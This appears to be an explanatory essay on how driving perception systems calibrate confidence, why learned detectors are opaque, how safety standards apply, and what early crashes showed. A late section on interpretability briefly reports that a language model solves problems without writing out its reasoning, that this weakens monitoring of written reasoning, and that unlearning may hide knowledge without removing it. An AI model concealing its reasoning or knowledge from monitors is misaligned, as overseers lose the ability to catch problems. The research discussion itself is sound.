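The support vector machine in a HOG detector gives each window a score that shows which side of the boundary it is on and how far away. A score of 2 is not a probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, added a second step, now called Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores after training:

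probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(A × score + B))

Engineers fit A and B to labelled examples. They should not use the classifier's training examples, because if the classifier separates those perfectly, fitting to them turns the curve into a step and every probability becomes 0 or 1.

*Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight yes-or-no problems, such as recognising letters and classifying medical data, none of which involved traffic. Support vector machines and boosted trees, which were also common in classical pedestrian detectors, were underconfident: they gave too few probabilities near 0 or 1. Naive Bayes was overconfident because it treats every feature as independent evidence, even when features are related.

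Support vector machine scores have no natural range, so the researchers rescaled them to make the lowest score 0 and the highest 1. The distortion in the result depends partly on this choice.

Neural networks and logistic regression were well calibrated without correction, and correcting the networks made them slightly worse. In 2005, engineers therefore had more reason to distrust the confidence scores of support vector machines than those of neural networks. After correction, however, support vector machines were among the best methods.

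### From well-calibrated networks to overconfident ones

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a newer 110-layer network called a ResNet. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, LeNet had an ECE of 4.85% and the ResNet 16.53%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, their ECEs were much closer, at 3.02% and 4.60%.

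Calibration got worse as they added layers, made layers wider or reduced weight decay. They don't claim to have proved the cause, but they offer an explanation based on the cross-entropy loss. For a correctly classified image, this loss is

loss = −log(confidence in the correct class)

Raising the confidence in a correct answer from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network that classifies almost all its training images correctly can therefore keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident. As a result, it makes mistakes on new images with high confidence. In one run, this stage of training also reduced the test error from 29% to 27%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen no reason to stop.

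Depth alone does not determine calibration. A three-layer network that classified news articles had a higher expected calibration error (8.02%) than a 152-layer ResNet that classified ImageNet photographs (5.48%).

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a simplified form of Platt scaling, worked very well. It divides all of a network's scores by the same number, the temperature T, before softmax converts the results into probabilities. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes give the first class a probability of 94%. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 74%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's accuracy does not change. Engineers choose T using labelled images that the network has not trained on.

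On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for the ResNet and from 4.85% to 2.02% for LeNet. After scaling, the deeper network was better calibrated.

Later networks needed less correction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several of the newest families were accurate and well calibrated, including vision transformers, which do not rely on the convolutional filters of earlier networks. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on images unlike the training data. The amount of pretraining data made little difference. One network had an ECE of about 1.8% whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images.

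*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models are often underconfident, and that their ECE can fall as images become less familiar, even though accuracy also falls. This can happen when a model's confidence starts out too low and its accuracy drops towards it. For example, a model that is 90% accurate and 80% confident has a gap of 10 points. If its accuracy falls to 80% and its confidence to 76%, the gap is only 4 points, but the model makes twice as many mistakes.

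Overconfidence is therefore not a fixed property of deep networks. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Minderer and colleagues tested a support vector machine on the same images, so their results don't show that deep networks are worse calibrated than classical learned perception.

### Detectors used in driving

Object detectors still need correction. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-based and a lidar-based detector on nuScenes, a driving dataset with ten object classes. Their version of ECE compares confidence with precision, the share of detections that are real. They tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which replaces Platt's curve with a series of rising steps. They fitted both corrections on ordinary scenes, then also tested them on scenes with artificially corrupted camera or lidar data.

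| Detector and conditions | Uncorrected | One temperature for all classes | Isotonic regression for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, ordinary scenes | 8.6% | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| Camera, corrupted scenes | 13.0% | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Lidar, ordinary scenes | 15.5% | 10.1% | 1.9% |
| Lidar, corrupted scenes | 22.5% | 15.8% | 7.1% |

A single temperature was much less effective than it had been for image classifiers. The classes probably needed different corrections because some are rare in the dataset. Fitting a separate isotonic regression for each class worked best on ordinary scenes. It was less accurate on corrupted scenes but still much better than no correction.

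Researchers had already used isotonic regression to calibrate support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers by 2002. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that isotonic regression greatly reduced calibration error for all the detectors and datasets tested, and that it worked better than Platt scaling.

All these corrections need labelled examples from conditions like those the car will meet. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, calls recalibration without such labels difficult. Correcting the confidence scores also does not restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which isotonic regression improved calibration, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

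The weather experiment by Mahin and colleagues shows that good calibration can be misleading on its own. The smallest YOLO detector had an ECE of 1.6% on clear days and 1.4% at night, while its average precision fell by 57.5%. Faint detections may explain part of this low ECE. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 20% on clear days to 28% in rain, and DETR's from 44% to 58% at night. DETR's average precision was only 28% even in clear weather, so it had not learned the task well, and its result is weak evidence about transformers in general.

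### Far from the training data

A model's calibration on familiar images does not show how it will perform on completely new ones. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the data, such as a blurred outline, from uncertainty in the model, which comes from gaps in what it has learned. An ordinary confidence score does not separate the two, so a network can assign high confidence to a sharp image of something absent from its training data.

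*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such predictions are almost unavoidable for a common type of network. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a separate linear function in each.

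Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards in a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. Each class's score then changes at a constant rate, so the class whose score rises fastest gets further and further ahead, and its softmax probability approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same linear function apart from a constant.

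Temperature scaling can't prevent this. Dividing the scores by 2 only means the input has to be about twice as far away to reach the same confidence.

Logistic regression has the same problem without any hidden layers. Its formula is

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

An input with a score of 1 gets a probability of 0.73. If the score has no constant term, multiplying the input by 5 raises the probability to 0.993, and multiplying it by 10 raises it to 0.99995, even though the scaled input may look nothing like the training data. A linear support vector machine with Platt scaling behaves the same way, so the problem is older than deep networks.

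A detector's features can limit how high its scores go. Contrast normalisation keeps HOG features within a narrow range, so brightening an image does not increase a HOG detector's score without limit. An unfamiliar object can still get a high score if its edges happen to match the detector's weights.

Some older classifiers avoid the problem. A radial-kernel classifier compares an input with stored training examples and gives each one less influence the further away it is:

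score = sum over examples of (weight × e^(−γ × distance²)) + constant

With one example of weight 3, γ = 1 and a constant of zero, the score is 1.10 at a distance of 1, 0.05 at a distance of 2 and almost zero at a distance of 3. Converting these scores as in logistic regression gives probabilities of 75%, 51% and 50%. Hein and colleagues proved that, without a constant, such a classifier gives every class nearly the same probability once the input is far enough from all the examples. Support vector machines with radial kernels usually include a constant, which their score approaches far from the examples. If the constant is large, they can still assign high confidence to unfamiliar inputs.

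This advantage may be hard to use with camera images. When a person moves a few pixels to the left, many pixel values change, so the new image could count as far from the old one. A radial classifier might then be unsure about ordinary pedestrians as well as strange objects.

### Confidence in unfamiliar images

The theorem about ReLU networks does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real and artificial images. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks, had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images. Its confidence was 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, and 82.5% on blurred random noise.

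One attempt to reduce this overconfidence added noise images to the training data and penalised high confidence on them, including on versions altered to make the network as confident as possible. Confidence fell to 26.3% on house numbers and to 10.0% on noise, the lowest value possible with ten classes. The network's error rate on its own classes did not increase. But confidence was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other objects that look more like the CIFAR-10 images. This result is more worrying for driving, because a new kind of delivery vehicle looks much more like a familiar van than like random noise.

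*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to the network and proves that this keeps the network's confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high far from the training data. The guarantee does not cover an unfamiliar object that resembles familiar ones.

Another approach is to run several networks, or the same network several times with random parts switched off, and treat disagreement between the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried both, but neither improved the calibration of the camera or lidar detector, partly because boxes from different runs were hard to match when objects stood close together.

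They had more success with software that estimates how closely a detected object's features resemble those of correctly detected objects in the training data, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. The method resembles a radial kernel, but it measures distance between learned features instead of pixels. On corrupted scenes, adding it to isotonic regression reduced the camera detector's calibration error only from 7.4% to 7.2%, but when they fitted the corrections in Boston and tested them in Singapore, the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

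### Error estimates in rule-based perception

Hand-written rules often give only a yes or a no. The Carnegie Mellon lidar software also gave a strength of detection, but this was not a probability. The software's 75% precision shows only how reliable a "yes" was on average, which does not distinguish a clear view of a pedestrian from a doubtful cluster of points in the rain. Engineers could use Platt scaling to convert the strength into a probability, but they would need labelled examples, and that part of the system would then learn from data.

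The software's Kalman filter did provide a measure of uncertainty, though for an object's position and velocity and not for whether it was a person. The filter predicts where an object will be, then combines the prediction with a new measurement. For a position along a line, its stated uncertainty after the measurement is

new variance = (P × R) ÷ (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction, R is the assumed variance of the sensor's errors, and variance is the square of the typical error. If the prediction has a typical error of 1 metre and the sensor 0.5 metres, the new variance is 0.2, which means a typical error of about 0.45 metres.

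The measurement itself does not appear in the formula. If rain increases the sensor's typical error to 2 metres and nobody changes R, the filter still reports 0.45 metres. It also continues to give the measurement 80% of the weight, so the true typical error is

√(0.2² × 1² + 0.8² × 2²) ≈ 1.6 metres

The filter is then overconfident by a factor of more than three, even though it uses no learning. It can also become overconfident if it assumes steady movement and a pedestrian suddenly stops. If the software mistakes a reading from tall grass for one from the person walking beside it, the filter treats the reading as another measurement of the person, so its stated uncertainty goes down while its position estimate gets worse.

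Unreliable uncertainty estimates therefore affect all three designs, but a misleading probability that an object is a person is mainly a problem in systems that learn from data. With a Kalman filter, engineers can at least read the assumptions and identify which one has failed.

Learned detectors can also estimate their own position errors. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained a camera detector and a lidar detector to do this, then checked whether the true position fell within the predicted range as often as it should have. The average gap was 4.4 percentage points for the camera detector and 4.7 for the lidar detector, rising to 5.1 and 6.4 on corrupted scenes. Unlike a Kalman filter with a fixed measurement noise covariance R, such a detector can output a wider range when an object is blurred, but only if it has learned to associate blur with larger errors.

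## Opacity: what engineers can inspect and verify

An engineer who suspects that a Kalman filter is overconfident can find the assumed sensor error in the code and correct it, but nobody can look up a deep network's assumptions this way. Whether opacity is therefore specific to deep learning depends on how well engineers understood the older detectors.

### What there is to read

A reviewer of the Carnegie Mellon lidar software can use common sense to judge the ground filter's height limits, but not to judge a threshold that someone tuned on recorded examples.

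A HOG detector has 3,780 weights, and each one belongs to an edge direction in a particular part of the window. The score is a sum, so engineers can calculate exactly how much each feature added to it or took away:

contribution = weight × value of the feature

If an image window containing a person scores −0.3, engineers can list the edges that lowered the score, perhaps those of a large bag. They cannot tell from the list why training gave those edges negative weights.

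Reading all the weights of a HOG detector at one per second takes about an hour, while reading VGG16's 138 million would take more than four years without a break. Most of VGG16's weights also mean little on their own, because the effect of a weight in an early layer depends on all the layers after it. Relevance heatmaps summarise the weights' combined effect, but two heatmap methods can disagree about the same network, as they did for traffic signs.

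Some classical detectors also had too many numbers to read, even though their features had names. The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag used about 330,000 hand-designed features, and its users did not discover the tag by reading its weights. Features lack names when training chooses them, however small the model is. The smallest network in Liu and He's experiment had only 7,000 parameters, few enough to read in an afternoon, but its features had no names.

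### A car in the sea

A deformable parts model once reported a car in a patch of sea water. This type of detector combines HOG features with a linear support vector machine and lets the parts of an object shift slightly. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used the mistake to introduce a tool for explaining such failures. They wrote that researchers were "often unable to explain the failures of object detection systems", with some blaming the features, some the training images, and even more the learning algorithm.

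Their tool turns HOG features back into a picture. Many different images produce nearly the same features, so there is no exact way to reverse the calculation. Vondrick and colleagues instead used millions of image patches to learn two matched sets of patterns. Each pattern in the first set is a small piece of image, and its partner in the second is the HOG description of that piece. To reverse a description, the software looks for a mixture of a few HOG patterns that reproduces it:

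HOG description ≈ mixture of HOG patterns

It then combines the matching image patterns in the same proportions to produce the picture.

The picture for the patch of sea showed a car. Cherries that had triggered a person detector looked like people in the pictures made from their features, and buses that had triggered a chair detector looked like chairs. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that HOG had discarded the details needed to tell these things apart, so more training images or a better learning algorithm would probably not correct the false alarms.

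The pictures should be interpreted with some caution because the software fills in details it learned from its training images. It could even colour grass and sky correctly, although HOG does not explicitly record colour. The software may therefore have added some of the car in the sea.

Vondrick and colleagues got better evidence from a test with people. They took about 5,000 of the detector's top detections for each of several categories and asked 25 people to judge each one from its HOG picture alone. The participants did about as well as the detector on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. They were almost always right when they saw the original photographs of the chairs, so most of the difficulty with chairs came from information missing from the HOG pictures. The tool that made the pictures lost a little of that information, since a much slower method recovered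 finer detail, but HOG probably lost most of it.

Another experiment tested how well people understand HOG features. Participants looked at 2,000 windows and chose which of 20 kinds of object each contained. They were right 38% of the time with the new pictures and 19% of the time with the standard diagram, which draws the edge directions in each cell. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. Doctoral students in computer vision at MIT were right only 23% of the time with the standard diagram.

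These students knew what every line in the diagram meant, but they usually could not tell what object the lines represented. A detector can therefore be hard to understand as a whole even when all its parts are named. HOG detectors were easier to inspect than deep networks, but engineers still needed a research tool to find out why one had mistaken the sea for a car.

The diagnosis led to a clear remedy, which was to replace the features. In a deep network, the features are harder to separate from the training data because the data determine them. The tool works on both designs. When applied to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, it produced blurry pictures that kept some of the original shapes and colours.

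### Which safety methods still apply

Engineers can check a component without understanding every weight, but many of the usual checks are designed for code that people can read. Of the 75 software methods listed in ISO 26262, the standard on faults, 34 apply to individual software units and 41 to the architecture that connects them. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) assesses whether each of the 34 would still work if the unit were a trained model.

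About 40% of the methods, roughly 14, would not apply to a neural network. For example, the standard discourages programmers from using one variable name for several purposes, but a network's weights have no variable names. Other methods need adapting. Reviewers can't walk through a neural network line by line, so they would need another way to review it.

The remaining methods work unchanged, mostly because they use only inputs and outputs. For instance, testers can still guess which inputs might cause errors. They can also deliberately damage the component, by breaking connections in a network or changing its weights at random, to see how the rest of the system responds.

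However, a method can apply without being very informative. Boundary-value testing, which checks inputs just above and below a limit, works well for a speed limit in the code, but nobody knows where the boundary lies between images of pedestrians and images of other things. Salay and colleagues also found that most of the highly recommended methods that work unchanged are for functions with lower safety requirements.

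Salay and colleagues define a machine learning component as any trained model, so their count is not specific to deep networks. The weights of a HOG detector would fail the same checks. Part of the problem is also the standard's bias towards languages such as C, which makes it awkward to apply to some other kinds of conventional programming. They therefore recommend that the standard state the purpose of each method, such as making software clearer, and let engineers choose how to achieve it.

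Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) were harsher in *Safely Entering the Deep*. They reported that monthly workshops with experts from the Swedish car industry confirmed that the standard "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). They also reviewed the research and surveyed other engineers. They pointed out that a DNN can have hundreds of millions of weights, and that code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing don't apply to it.

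But Borg and colleagues also mention that the standard already exempted model-based development from some of its requirements. In this kind of development, engineers typically draw a model and generate code from it. Borg and colleagues compare deep networks with "conventional systems", meaning systems that can't learn from experience, so they too leave out the HOG detector. Including it separates several obstacles that people tend to group together as "opacity".

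| Obstacle | Hand-written rules | HOG detector | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reason for the numbers | Only for tuned thresholds | Yes, for the weights | Yes |
| Examples replace a full definition | Only for tuned thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Too many numbers to read | No | Barely | Yes |
| Features without names | No | No | Yes |
| Retraining on the same examples can give a different model | No training | No | Yes |

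The first two obstacles come from fitting parameters to examples, and the third comes from model size. The last two distinguish a deep network from a HOG detector. Salay and colleagues call the last one instability. A retrained network may have a very different internal structure even if it behaves much like the old one, so engineers may not be able to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

They also distinguish causes of failure from the failures themselves. A mistake in the training set or the learning algorithm is a cause that hand-written software does not have, but the result is a wrong output for some input, as with most software errors. A needless stop, for example, has the same effect on the car behind whether it came from a weight or a threshold. They therefore see no need to change how engineers analyse failures.

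They also did not want to ban machine learning from perception. They accepted the 2012 argument that nobody can fully specify a pedestrian, and suggested that tasks such as recognizing one may require learned components. They proposed requiring conventional programming where a complete specification is possible and partial specifications elsewhere. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted the software requirements one by one for supervised learning and added new ones to fill the gaps. It described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "still in its infancy".

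### Repairing a missed pedestrian

Opacity becomes a practical problem when engineers have to fix something. Suppose the system fails to detect a person standing still at the kerb, and engineers try to correct the mistake in each of the three designs.

In the lidar software, the cause is easy to find: a low distance score, which the formula multiplies by the scores for size and variation. With invented scores between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.3, the person might get

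0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072

An engineer could set a minimum of 0.5 for the distance score. The person's result then rises to 0.36, and the software detects the person. This edit can only raise scores, so the classifier will still recognise everyone it recognised before. But a post with a size score of 0.8, a distance score of 0.1 and a variation score of 0.9 also rises from 0.072 to 0.36, and is now reported as a person. Because the two results are equal, no threshold can separate them. The engineer can predict from the formula that the new errors will involve objects the software previously rejected only because they did not move.

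A HOG detector ignores movement, so it would miss the person for another reason, such as a signpost that breaks up their outline. The engineers could add pictures of people beside signposts and retrain the support vector machine. This changes the weights for every window, but there is a limit to the side effects. Each of the 105 blocks in a HOG description has a length of at most 1 after contrast normalisation, so the whole description has a length of at most √105, or about 10.2. It follows that

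largest change in any score ≤ 10.2 × length of the change in the weights + change in the constant

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the length is 0.02 and the constant stays the same, no score can move by more than about 0.2. Every window that previously scored above 0.2 will still count as a person, including windows that nobody has tested. The guarantee is useless if the weights change a lot, and it no longer holds if the engineers adjust the features, for example by making the cells smaller. And if the HOG descriptions of the person and the signpost are too similar, retraining won't help at all.

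With a deep network, the engineers would also add pictures and retrain, but they have no comparably simple way to limit what else might change. They have to test the new network on old cases, and a better average score does not rule out new failures. If the old network found 9,000 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one finds 9,100, the new one may find all of the original 9,000 plus 100 more, or it may miss 300 of them and find 400 others. Engineers can tell which by comparing the two networks' results for each pedestrian.

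If the new network finds every pedestrian in a random sample of 3,000 that the old one found, the engineers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of all those the old one found. For rare cases, such as wheelchair users at night, they may have only a few dozen examples, so even a perfect result would give much less assurance.

Salay and colleagues warn about instability after retraining but don't measure it, and there seem to be no experiments that count such regressions in both older and newer pedestrian detectors. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same images, which gives some idea of the risk. Based on the spread they measured, the difference in accuracy between two random networks from this group has a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 3.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Retraining from a new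 random start could therefore make a network several points worse on poor images while barely changing its ordinary test score. Continuing from the existing weights would probably cause less disruption.

Engineers can also leave the network alone and change the system around it. Salay and colleagues give the example of a rule that rejects any pedestrian more than 9 feet tall. Such a rule is easy to review, but it can only remove false alarms and doesn't help when the network misses a person. To catch missed people, they suggest running several recognisers with different models and training sets and treating disagreement between them as a warning. Borg and colleagues recommend a safety cage, separate software that keeps the system within safe limits. Both approaches make it less important to understand the network, and both would also work with a HOG detector.

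### Driving without a list of objects

These repairs depend on engineers being able to see which pedestrian the detector missed. Some driving systems have no detector to examine, because a single network turns sensor data directly into steering or a planned path.

The idea of mapping sensor images directly to steering is older than deep learning. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described ALVINN, a neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output a steering direction for a van. With one hidden layer of 29 units, ALVINN was tiny by current standards, but it still didn't produce a list of the objects on the road for a reviewer to check.

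Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end designs. Safety engineers normally divide a system into components, give each one a requirement and check it separately. A trained end-to-end network may develop parts with recognisable functions, but nobody specified those parts, and retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them. Salay and colleagues therefore argue that such a network has no unit level, which is where the 34 methods apply.

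Research shows that end-to-end training can, in some cases, need exponentially more data than a system with a programmed architecture. In a simplified example, a scene has three independent features with ten variants each. Separate components could learn the variants from 30 examples, but a system that had to learn every combination separately would need 1,000. With six features, the numbers would be 60 and a million. Real networks generalise across combinations to some extent, so the difference in practice depends on the task.

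A failure is harder to classify when the system produces no list of objects. If a car with separate components does not brake for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether the pedestrian was in the perception component's output. If so, the mistake lies in the planning. In a purely end-to-end network, they see only that the planned path was wrong. Some systems trained end to end do detect objects. The planner tested in *CADET* did, so Guo and colleagues could remove the objects one at a time and measure the effect on its path.

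Vision-language models can also give engineers a written explanation to inspect. Nvidia's Alpamayo, one of the models that Mammen and colleagues tested in glare and fog, can produce one together with a planned path. Engineers can review a sentence about a cyclist ahead far more easily than 10 billion parameters, but the sentence is useful only if the cyclist exists and affected the path.

Models of this kind sometimes describe objects that are not in the image, a failure known as object hallucination. Earlier systems also reported false objects. The lidar software on the bus registered a splash of water as an object, and the person detector found people in cherries, but engineers could point to the laser points or edges responsible. If a model mentions a nonexistent cyclist mainly because cyclists are common in descriptions of similar streets, there may be nothing in the image to point to.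 A separate detector or a lidar can check whether anything is there, which is another reason to keep one in the car.

An explanation can also describe the scene correctly but leave out what determined the path. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team worries that reading a model's written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch problems. Whether this also applies to driving models is an open question, but engineers can test individual explanations. If an explanation mentions a cyclist, and the path stays the same when engineers edit the cyclist out of the image, the cyclist was probably not the reason for the path.

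### Is opacity permanent?

Engineers would depend less on such explanations if researchers could read a network's internal parts directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers are much closer to this than the field had believed.

Many researchers had thought single neurons were the wrong unit to study because they seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

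Cammarata now thinks this was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata improved the architecture and retrained the network, without changing its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were. Smaller versions were also easy to interpret, but their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car.

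This result is encouraging for driving because InceptionV1 works with images. It suggests that some of the opacity came from design choices that engineers can change. But InceptionV1 labels whole photographs, while a detector for driving also has to locate objects. The readable version also had to be trained from scratch, so the result does not make the networks already in cars easier to read.

Cammarata's other main results concern language models. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained, which would be tens of thousands of neurons in a network with a million.

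Other researchers are more cautious. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% differ at least partly because Cammarata is counting neurons with an identifiable function, while Hilton seems to mean explaining how the whole model works. A model can be hard to explain even when all its features are understood. Every feature in HOG detectors had a known meaning from the start, but specialists still struggled to explain the detectors' mistakes. Cammarata also accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

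Two large interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, and Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic a year later. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave. Its newer tools already support monitors in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

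One of these tools translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the language model they are studying to describe an internal state in words, and another copy to reconstruct the state from that description. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description contains more information about the state. The method could perhaps be adapted to a vision-language driving model, but an ordinary pedestrian detector outputs boxes and scores, so a copy of it can't write the descriptions.

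Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons in language models are useful for safety work. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Most of the methods they examined for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If the same happens when engineers retrain a pedestrian detector to stop using a shortcut, the shortcut could return under conditions that their tests did not cover. Nobody seems to have checked this in driving perception.

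Researchers have begun to apply interpretability methods to driving networks, though mostly with the approach that Cammarata considers unnecessary. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) accepts superposition as the explanation for neurons that mix concepts, and uses a sparse autoencoder to separate them. This is a second, smaller model that rewrites the network's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

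internal activity ≈ dictionary × a list of numbers that are mostly zero

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few patterns at a time, and researchers hope each pattern will correspond to something a person can name. Vondrick and colleagues similarly rebuilt HOG features from a few patterns, but here researchers want to interpret the patterns themselves. If Cammarata's claim also holds for driving networks, engineers could study the neurons directly and avoid the errors of this extra model.

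*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find patterns in the internal activations of a small planner that scores possible paths from a single front camera. The patterns revealed the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, although the autoencoders had no route labels. Using the patterns to adjust the planner's scores reduced the average error of its planned positions over five seconds by 3.44%.

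The route is much easier to recover than the reason a car failed to brake for one unusual pedestrian. All the tests were also open-loop, meaning the planner's choices did not affect what it encountered next. The researchers edited objects in the camera images to see which patterns responded, then changed the patterns directly to see how the planned path changed. The two effects were generally in the same direction, but the agreement was only moderate, and some patterns that responded to the edits had no clear effect on braking. An engineer who finds a pattern that responds to pedestrians may therefore still not know whether the car will stop for one.

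## Failures on the road in 2007, 2016 and 2018

Whether a car stops for a pedestrian also depends on the software that tracks objects, predicts their movements and applies the brakes. A detector's test scores don't measure these steps, but crash investigators can sometimes examine logs of all of them. Three well-documented crashes allow a comparison between eras: a collision between two driverless vehicles at a robot race in 2007, a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test vehicle in Arizona in 2018.

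Engineers who had built the two race vehicles analysed the first crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the other two. Its reports describe what the cars' software did but do not identify the type of algorithm that classified objects, so neither crash is evidence about deep networks. Three crashes can show that a type of failure has happened, but not how often it happens.

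### Two robots at an intersection

On November 3, 2007, eleven driverless vehicles competed in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race that the American military's research agency held at a former air base in California. About four and a half hours in, MIT's Talos, a Land Rover, cut in front of Cornell's Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe, just as Skynet was moving off. They collided at low speed, and both finished the race. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) uses the logs of both vehicles to work out the causes.

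Skynet had reached the intersection first. Its software had to match each laser or radar measurement to an object, and a wrong match created an obstacle that did not exist. This phantom lasted about two seconds, long enough for the planning software to classify the lane as blocked and back the vehicle up. Skynet went into this recovery mode ten times during the six-hour race. On its second attempt at the turn, small measurement errors near some concrete barriers made the way seem blocked again, so it stopped and waited. Then the measurements shifted slightly, the path seemed clear, and Skynet drove forward while Talos was passing on its left.

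Talos's software classed an object as moving only if its speed was above 3 metres per second, and as static otherwise. Skynet was moving at about half that speed, so Talos treated it as a group of static objects, did not predict any movement, and planned a path close in front of it. If Skynet had been faster than the threshold, Talos would have marked the area ahead of Skynet as off limits and given way. People usually walk at about 1.4 metres per second, so the software would have classed a walking pedestrian as static too.

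The MIT engineers set the threshold so high because a lower one would have produced more false detections of moving cars. As Talos drove past a gap, different parts of the wall behind the gap came into view, and the laser data could look exactly like a car moving in the opposite direction.

The threshold also played a part in other incidents that day. An hour and a half before the crash with Skynet, Talos collided with another team's vehicle, Caroline, which was creeping forward and which Talos also treated as static. Later, Talos turned across the path of a third slow vehicle without hitting it.

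Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors. The last column of the table sorts them by the part of the system responsible.

| Vehicle | Contributing factor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Talos | A bug made the lane 3 metres too wide, so Talos passed a car it should have queued behind | Software fault in the map used for planning |
| Talos | It could not track slow objects | Perception rule, chosen because of sensor limits |
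| Talos | It did not expect a stopped vehicle to set off | System design |
| Talos | It gave too much priority to getting into its lane | Planning rule |
| Skynet | It assigned measurements to the wrong objects and created phantoms | Hand-designed tracking method |
| Skynet | It did not allow for a vehicle moving alongside it | Planning rule and sensor placement |
| Skynet | Its model of the lane was too narrow at the turn | Planning rule |

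None of the seven involves a component trained on labelled examples. The bug is a fault of the kind ISO 26262 covers. Most of the others are functional insufficiencies, because the software worked as its engineers had intended. However, Skynet's radars and rear camera came with proprietary software, so Fletcher and colleagues could not describe how every input was calculated.

### A vehicle that lost its place in the queue

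Talos had no category for vehicles because an earlier version of its software had one and counted anything roughly the size of a car as a car, which caused many false alarms in cluttered streets.

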